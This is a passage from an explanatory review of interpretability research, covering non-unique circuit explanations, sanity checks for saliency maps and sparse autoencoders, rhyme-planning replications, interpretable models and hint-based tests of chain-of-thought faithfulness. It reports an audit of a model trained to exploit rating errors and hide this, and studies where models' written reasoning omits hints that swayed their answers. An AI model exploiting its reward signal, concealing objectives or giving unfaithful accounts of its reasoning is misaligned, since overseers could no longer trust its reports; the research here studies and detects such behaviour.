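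Attributions are also easy to misread as facts about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews findings that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose one hospital sensor records a patient's heart signal mixed with electrical noise, while another records only the noise. A good model would subtract the noise reading from the mixed one. The noise reading would then correctly get an attribution, because the model uses it, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that the noise is related to heart disease.

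### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Attributions reveal little about what happens inside a model, so an engineer might hope that its internals determine a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether they do, using networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, a logical function that equals 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

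An algorithm can compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B, in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check whether only A is 1 or only B is 1. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers' usual methods could identify which algorithm a network had learned.

Méloux and colleagues use a strategy they call where-then-what, which first finds a circuit that can do the whole job alone and then works out what each of its neurons does. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of the neurons in each circuit. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations.

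A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so that it outputs 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts any output above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron is an OR gate, while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it is an AND gate. Both descriptions fit the neuron, and either may fit the whole circuit if the researcher interprets the later neurons to match.

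The opposite strategy, what-then-where, starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that could be carrying it out. Researchers run the network on one input, replace the chosen neurons' activity with their activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms, and both passed this test. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, not counting redundant versions of the same match.

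Altogether this one network had 45,702 explanations. Most were incompatible, meaning that they named different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different neurons.

As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 with what-then-where. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the number did not fall significantly further after four gates.

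These are toy networks, and XOR has only four cases, so an explanation can fit them all fairly easily. That partly accounts for the huge counts. A language model handles far more varied inputs, and the experiment with several gates gives some reason to hope that this variety reduces the number of valid explanations. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

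Interventions also become less informative if researchers can translate between the network and the algorithm however they like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that they can then match any network perfectly to any algorithm, provided, roughly, that different inputs produce different internal states and the network can produce every possible output. A sufficiently complex translation can carry out the algorithm by itself, and in experiments such translations achieved perfect matches even in networks with random weights.

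Researchers can avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which just rescale and mix the neurons' values. But they must then assume that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. A perfect match is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless the researcher can also justify the translation.

### Two circuits for one task in a language model

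In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for competing explanations in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use for this kind of work. They mainly tested the model on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary.

Chen and colleagues treat GPT-2 small as a set of components joined by about 32,500 connections, called edges. A circuit is a subset of edges that can do the task when all the other edges carry nothing. They used an automatic search to find one circuit, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, 4.1 per cent of all the edges that appear in either. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

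Tests on grammar and code documentation gave similar results, with overlaps between 5.1 and 11 per cent. The penalty accounts for part of the difference between the circuits, because two searches that differed only in their random starting point shared 18.5 per cent of their edges on the task with names. The penalised pair shared 64 per cent of their components but connected them differently.

Some of the results suggest a shared mechanism. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit across 20 searches, but a circuit of those 11 alone completed over 90 per cent of the sentences correctly. A circuit of only three of them completed 86.7 per cent. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing all three cut its accuracy from 100 to 31 per cent.

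When Chen and colleagues excluded those three edges, the search could not find a circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the sentences into two groups, by whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair. They conclude that no edge is indispensable. That is true of each edge individually, but the results also fit the view that the full task depends on a small core, and that the circuits differ mainly in what they add to it.

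Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why there are so many circuits. Each edge adds something to the model's scores for the possible next words. Suppose six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points to the score for Mary. The edges worth 1 and 6 add 7 points together, as do those worth 2 and 5 and those worth 3 and 4, even though these pairs share no edges. With thousands of edges, there can be vastly more subsets than noticeably different totals, so many subsets will have almost the same effect. If Mary is also well ahead of John, small differences in the total will not change the answer.

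The formal proof assumes that the contributions of edges approximately add up in this way and that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's. It leaves out the normalisation layers that rescale values inside real models. Counting alone shows only that two circuits will agree with each other, and they could agree on the wrong name. So the theory makes the finding less surprising, but the evidence that both circuits work comes from the experiments. These cover simple tasks in GPT-2 small and one other small model, Pythia-160M, whose circuits were mostly less accurate.

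Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, extended the question to more recent but still small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between one and two billion weights. The models had to solve two-step riddles. In one, the model has to work out that a question refers to Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, before it can answer "Scar".

For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with what it had been on a question about the intermediate step. In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, for example Simba instead of Scar. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer.

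Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test. If it holds, it may be easier to find a single explanation for a model's confident answers than for its less confident ones.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

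Circuits could differ harmlessly, as two street maps of a city can leave out different side roads and still both be usable by a driver. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, if A B C D appears and A B C appears later, the right continuation is D.

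Makou and colleagues ran the search separately on common and rare tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The edges of the resulting 75 circuits differed between groups, which could suggest that the models had one mechanism for common tokens and another for rare ones. But edges that appeared only in one group's circuits also helped with the other groups. In every model except the smallest, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between groups also did not disturb the results.

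Makou and colleagues attribute the differences to the search method, which removes edges one by one as long as the model keeps performing well. If either of two edges would be enough, the search keeps only one, and a slight change in the examples can change which one. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

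Jingcheng Niu worked on both this study and the one by Chen and colleagues. Their results are more similar than the titles suggest. In both, the circuits looked very different but had a small core that accounted for most of their performance.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) argues that the differences can be real. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task with two names, but varied seven choices an analyst must make, including how to switch off an edge and how to score a circuit. All the options came from published software or research. Of the combinations tested, 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4 per cent of their edges. The circuits' behaviour also agreed hardly more than chance would predict, whereas approximate descriptions of one mechanism would be expected to agree more closely.

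Mahale then converted each circuit into a short statement about how the model works. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from many components in the early layers. The next most common, from 28 per cent, was that it came from a few components in the late layers. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. Much of this disagreement was about the size of the circuit. When two circuits were the same size, their statements differed on which layers were responsible in 27 per cent of cases.

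Both studies could be right, because Makou and colleagues kept their method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method. Some scoring methods test whether a circuit can do the task alone, and others test whether the model fails without it, so their correct answers may differ. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the statements still disagreed 59 per cent of the time when Mahale compared only analyses that used the same scoring method. Mahale's study covers one model and one task, so it is unclear how common such disagreement is elsewhere.

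### When one explanation is needed

Some researchers do not think an explanation has to be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, treats explanations as simplified models that people use for prediction and control. By that standard, two different explanations can both be good. Méloux and colleagues mention a parallel in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different basic quantities but predict the same motion.

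The refused loan applicant would have got the loan with either one account or four. A fifth year in the job would also have been enough, because it brings the score to 1. "Too many accounts", "too few accounts" and "too few years in the job" are therefore all true explanations, in the sense that acting on any one of them would succeed. An applicant who only wants the loan can pick whichever is easiest.

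Explanations of a network's internals can conflict more seriously, by predicting different results for an experiment that nobody has run. Suppose a network has two pathways, A and B, and either is enough to cause a refusal. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B are equally short, and each pathway reproduces the refusal by itself. But an engineer who believes A is responsible will expect the refusals to stop when it is removed, and B will still cause them.

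*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this situation overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. In this example, engineers could remove A alone, then B alone, then both. The refusals would stop only when both were gone, which rules out the two simpler explanations. This is harder in a real model because there are so many combinations to test. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but 30 neurons have more than a billion subsets.

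Uniqueness also matters when an explanation serves as evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Mahale argues that filing a circuit as documentation is worthwhile only if another competent analyst, using the same system and tools, would file something compatible. Even the most lenient version of Mahale's proposed test requires at least 80 per cent of reasonable analyses to produce the same statement. In the GPT-2 study, the most common statement came from 41 per cent of analyses. For the vaguest kind of statement, which had only two possible versions, the figure was 73 per cent.

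A complete explanation is most needed when blame or a remedy depends on the true cause. Suppose pathway A in a lender's model refuses applicants with low incomes and pathway B refuses women. A woman with a low income asks why she was refused, and the lender replies that her income was too low. This is true, and removing B would not have changed her result. But a court hearing a discrimination claim would need to know about B, which also refuses women with high incomes. If a third pathway also refused women, removing B would not end the discrimination.

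The court might not need a circuit to discover this. Paired test applications of the kind Diakopoulos proposed, differing only in the applicant's sex, would reveal B, but only if some listed high incomes. At low incomes, the lender would refuse both the man and the woman, so the test would show no difference.

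## Tests of the tools that explain models

Even when several explanations fit a model equally well, a tool that produces only one of them may describe something real. Researchers can check this by applying the tool to a case where they already know part of the answer. The easiest such case is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any learned skill the tool detects there is an error.

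### Scrambling the weights

In a randomisation test, researchers run an explanation tool on a trained network, replace the network's weights with random numbers, and run the tool again. If the explanation stays the same, it did not depend on what the network had learned.

The lender's published model can illustrate this. At the refused applicant's values, four years in the job and two accounts, the score has a slope of 2 for years and −4 for accounts. Suppose one tool reports these slopes, and another names the largest number on the application, which is the four years. Swapping two of the model's weights, the 1 that multiplies a in h₁ and the 3 that multiplies b in h₂, raises the slope for years to 6, so the first tool's explanation changes. The second tool would name the years whatever the weights were, so its answer sounds reasonable but contains no information about the model.

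Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Their main version had four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for a picture, such as a photograph of a bird, using the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights in the layer nearest the output and compute the map again.
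3. Continue down through the network, one layer or block at a time, until nothing it learned remains.
4. Measure how closely each new map resembles the original.

Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps however much of the network was randomized. GradCAM and the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output for each pixel, passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomization, but the pattern of pixels that counted for and against the prediction disappeared almost immediately. This method multiplies the slopes by the pixel values, so the shape of the picture stays visible whatever the network does.

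Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise their examples, and did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model, produced images very similar to some of the saliency maps. Someone who saw such a map could easily conclude that the network had used the right part of the picture.

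Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures caused some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and a correct map would then highlight it. They made pictures containing two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one on a certain list. Guided BackProp then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one.

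So Guided BackProp's maps do depend on the model to some extent. But people mostly use saliency maps on ordinary pictures, where Guided BackProp can produce much the same map for a trained network and one with randomized weights. Yona and Greenfeld's result also weakens the test, because a method that passes on one set of pictures may fail on another.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 10,000 places that contain no signal and accept any result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, they should expect about 500 false discoveries.

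*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and collects similar results from machine learning. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from feature attributions, from circuit searches and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's internal states. The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

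- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample, the random starting point or the settings, or comes from testing too many things, as with the salmon.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when someone describes a curve with a straight line.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as happened with the XOR networks.
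- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from a network and concludes that the network uses the concept.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparison with random networks catches many mismatches. Neither removes non-identifiability.

The proposed comparison works like this. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and count the number k of copies that score at least as well as the trained network. The chance of such a result, if training had made no difference, is at most about

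p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the internal states of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but the test could not, on any layer, distinguish them from probes on randomised copies of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies. Much of the information was already in the words, and the random layers had passed it along.

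A third experiment had a better result for interpretability. It tested other researchers' finding that language models represent where places are in the world. In the small model Pythia-160M, the numbers that represent each word before any layer has processed it already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the finding held, but the layers contributed much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

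### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Anthropic found the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate the concepts that a model's neurons mix together. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers x that a layer produces for a piece of text and rebuilds it as a sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, which researchers treat as a candidate feature, and each z is zero or a positive number that measures how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity as small as possible:

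‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, so the first term measures the error. The second term grows when many features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If training works as intended, each text activates only a few features, and each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. To compute one common score, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. Accurate predictions result in a high interpretability score.

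*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights to sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the random copies received interpretability scores similar to those of the original models, especially at the larger sizes. The scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced the input with fresh noise at every word.

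One feature of an untrained model responded to the word "papers". Such a feature is easy to describe and predict, but it only reflects that the same word always enters the network as the same numbers. The trained model had features like this too, but others covered a broader idea, such as economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. In later layers, this number rose for the trained model but not for the random ones. Sparse autoencoders can therefore detect some of what a model has learned, even though the usual scores do not show it.

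In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first created artificial data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions and combined about 20 of them at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four designs of autoencoder all accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent, and found almost every feature in an easier version where all were equally common. The choice of design matters, but someone who looked only at the 71 per cent would have had no reason to prefer the fourth design.

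They then turned to real language models and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had random parts. The random versions scored almost as well:

| What the score measures | Ordinary training | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model's internal numbers | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting when a feature is active from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
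| Changing one fact in the model without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last score covers edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

These near-ties are less damaging than they look, because several of them depend on a lenient baseline. The baseline's directions started out random but could move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. At that limit, 0.8² or 64 per cent of a direction's squared length still comes from the random start, which leaves 36 per cent for training to determine. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the rebuilding score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. In recognising concepts, however, the completely frozen version still tied with the ordinary one at 0.70. Among tens of thousands of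 random directions, some will match a concept by accident.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general. A developer could show a regulator a large dictionary of features with an average interpretability score of 0.90, and the regulator would still not know how much of that score came from the model's training.

### Circuits for a task

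Similarly, a circuit, or set of model components, can be important to a task without revealing much about how the model does it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore tested two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

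The researchers used six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, and five models with roughly two to four billion weights each. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 per cent of the model's parts with the highest attribution scores, first using large components, each containing many neurons or handling one pattern of attention between words, and then using individual neurons.

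| | Large components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components were stable and much the same for every task, while circuits made of neurons were specific to the task but changed with nearly every example. Li and Subramani also tried features from a sparse autoencoder on one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

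For most tasks, removing the circuit the search found did more harm than removing a random set of components of the same size. Some large components were mostly specific to addition. When they were removed, the models lost 95 per cent of their accuracy at addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. But for most tasks, an engineer who removed a circuit of large components to disable one skill would damage the others about as much.

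Two search methods applied to the same task produced component circuits that shared 23 per cent of their combined parts, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits that shared 56 per cent. A published circuit may therefore reflect the search method more than the task.

Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable interpretation, that a model reuses general machinery for many purposes, which helps it handle new problems. If so, the overlap would be a real fact about the model, and researchers would be wrong to expect a separate circuit for each task.

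### Whether language models plan their rhymes

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported finding a plan inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features and added one for "green", the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

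This is good evidence, because the explanation predicted the result of an intervention. But the Anthropic researchers reported that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Other people could not repeat the whole experiment, because the model and the tool for finding its features were private.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the intervention on four small open models, using seven combinations of models and open tools. The results differed among the three claims in the original finding.

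The first claim, that the intervention works at only one position in the text, replicated in all seven combinations. Jacopin could detect an effect in 247 of the 444 pairs of prompt and substitute rhyme, and the claim held for all 247. But the effect was large enough to alter the generated text in only two of the seven combinations. Random interventions also had their greatest influence at the same position, though that influence was much weaker.

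The second claim, that the effective position for intervening is the line break, did not replicate. In the open models, the effective position was next to the rhyme word, where an intervention can simply push the model towards a different next word. Jacopin also found no support for the third claim, that features for the coming rhyme gather at the line break.

Intervening at the line break had a short-lived effect. In one model, the added word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match it. Jacopin then avoided feature-finding tools and replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with its state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 when nothing was changed, a difference that chance could easily explain.

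Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models, and planning may appear only as models grow. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found some evidence for this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In models that planned, a feature for an upcoming word such as "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a" before it. This ability increased with size. The models also often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

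The two studies are compatible, and together they make it plausible that Anthropic found a real plan in a larger model. They also show that a mechanism found in one model may not exist in another, so an inspector would have to check each model separately.

### Faults found by looking inside

Finding out whether something is wrong with a model can be easier than describing its whole mechanism. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rated its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know about this hidden objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Those three had access to the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

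The researchers in this experiment knew the right answer because they had planted the fault themselves. Some teams used sparse autoencoders but could also search the training data, so the experiment is clearer evidence for the value of deep access than for any particular tool. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to real use, because nobody had planted the signs that the model believed it was being evaluated.

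An auditor can do this kind of work with an imperfect tool. If a feature suggests that a model has a hidden objective, the auditor can test the suspicion by changing the feature, searching the data or running the model in new situations. False alarms take time to check, but they need not lead to a false conclusion. It is much riskier to rely on a tool when it finds nothing, because an autoencoder that misses most features could easily miss the one that matters.

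Leading teams have recently set more modest goals for interpretability. In April 2025, Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported that simple probes recognised harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, and said it would give autoencoders less priority. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues from the same team recommended trying simple methods first and judging progress by tasks with measurable results.

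The result with the probes counts against one tool, but it also supports studying the internals of models. A probe that recognises harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows how the model represents harm. But neither such a probe nor a successful search for hidden objectives explains why someone was refused a loan.

### Using interpretable models instead

In a 2019 article whose title begins *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can follow from the start. A simpler model that explains a complex one must sometimes disagree with it. If it never did, the organisation could use the simpler model and discard the original. The person who receives an explanation usually cannot tell whether the two models disagree in their case.

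Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must always be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as a person's age or number of previous loans, and have been carefully prepared, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. One reason to expect this, according to Rudin, is that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

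Rudin's best-known example predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

On the same data, this short list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts. The comparison puts the burden of proof on a seller who says a secret or complex model is necessary, though it does not prove that a simple one will always do as well. A court could ask for the best interpretable model to be tested alongside the seller's.

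Language is harder because the raw input is a string of words, with no short list of meaningful variables. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to build an interpretable language model, Steerling-8B, with about eight billion weights. The paper's last author is Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 work on saliency maps. The team at Guide Labs first built a library of over 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. They then placed a layer of concepts between the main network and the part that chooses the next word. The score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and from a remainder that the library does not cover. A user can reduce a concept's influence by turning down its contribution directly.

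Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments spanning a thousandfold range of computation, adding the concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. As computation increased, the model also predicted concepts more accurately, and more of its output passed through them.

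This is encouraging evidence that Rudin's claim about accuracy may extend beyond tables of data, although Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading commercial models. The model is interpretable in a narrower sense than the three rules for defendants. A person can see how much a concept such as medical risk contributed to a word, but an ordinary network with billions of weights still determines whether that concept is present. The labels also come from a trained program, so its mistakes become part of what each concept means.

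A model that a person can follow completely may still be wrong about the world. The three rules predict arrests, and an arrest depends on the police as well as on the person arrested. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, and 200 people in each commit a crime. The police arrest 100 of these people in the first district and 50 in the second. A model trained on these records will correctly predict a 10 per cent chance of arrest in the first district and 5 per cent in the second. If a court treats these figures as the chance of committing a crime, it will wrongly consider people in the first district twice as dangerous. Testing the model on later arrests would make it look accurate, because those records have the same flaw.

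Readers can catch such an error if they know something that the data leave out. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an interpretable model of pneumonia deaths which indicated that having asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern arose because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. Doctors recognised the mistake in the interpretable model because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. The rule about previous offences, however, would look reasonable to a judge who did not know how the police had patrolled the two districts.

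## Tests of the reasons language models give for their answers

A judge can follow Rudin's three rules because they are short. A large language model is far too complicated to follow in this way, but anyone can read its chain of thought, which is in ordinary language. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that 5² + 12² = 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

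A reader can check every line of the working and confirm that 30 is correct, but this doesn't show that the model reached 30 that way. A language model runs many processes at once, and a single line of text can describe at most one of them. The model may have memorised this triangle, for instance, or settled on an answer before it finished writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions research by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

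But a model can also use its chain of thought to work out the answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so once the model has written 169, it can use that number in later steps. On a hard problem, the model may need to write out its steps to calculate the answer.

### Four requirements for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They divide this into four requirements:

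- **Causal relevance.** Each step must matter to the answer. In one test, researchers deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer must come from the reasoning, and not from something that the reasoning only justifies. If the triangle question came with a false note that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, a model might copy that line and answer 32 without mentioning the note.
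- **Completeness.** The chain must disclose every critical factor, though not every internal calculation. A medical model might justify a diagnosis by the patient's symptoms and leave out a misleading pattern in its training data that it had relied on.
- **Soundness.** The steps must meet the standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or law. A model might calculate the triangle's third side as 16 cm and then use the correct 13 cm in the next step, with no sign of a correction.

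Barez and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. An accurate report of bad reasoning would be unsound, but an engineer would still need to see it. The triangle example looks more like a failure of completeness, since the chain of thought does not show where the model got 13.

### The hint test

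Much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from a test that plants a hint in the question and checks whether the chain mentions it. Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
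4. Check whether the chain acknowledges the hint, and calculate the share of these cases in which it does.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its chain of thought mentions the hint in 140 of those 200 cases. Its faithfulness rate is 70 per cent. The other 60 chains of thought justify a wrong answer without mentioning the hint that apparently led to it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models then often chose A on the new question, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the result is evidence against the simplest picture of a chain of thought,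 in which the question produces the chain and the chain alone produces the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to the models' prompts. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The models' written reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it included it.

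Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 models whose weights are public. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly higher for larger models.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in the earlier one, but this difference does not show that models have become more open since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the provider may have updated the model.

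The scoring method alone can greatly change how faithful a model's stated reasoning appears. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 reasoning chains in several ways. One method searched for key phrases and passed the remaining chains to a panel of three language models. Another asked Claude Sonnet 4 alone whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

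| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All hints | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Most of the disagreement about the professor hint comes from chains that mention the professor's opinion but do not present it as the reason for the answer. A reader of such a chain at least knows that the hint was there. Whether that is enough depends on the reader's purpose, so neither column is right for every use. The choice of method also changes which model looks best, since Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by the other.

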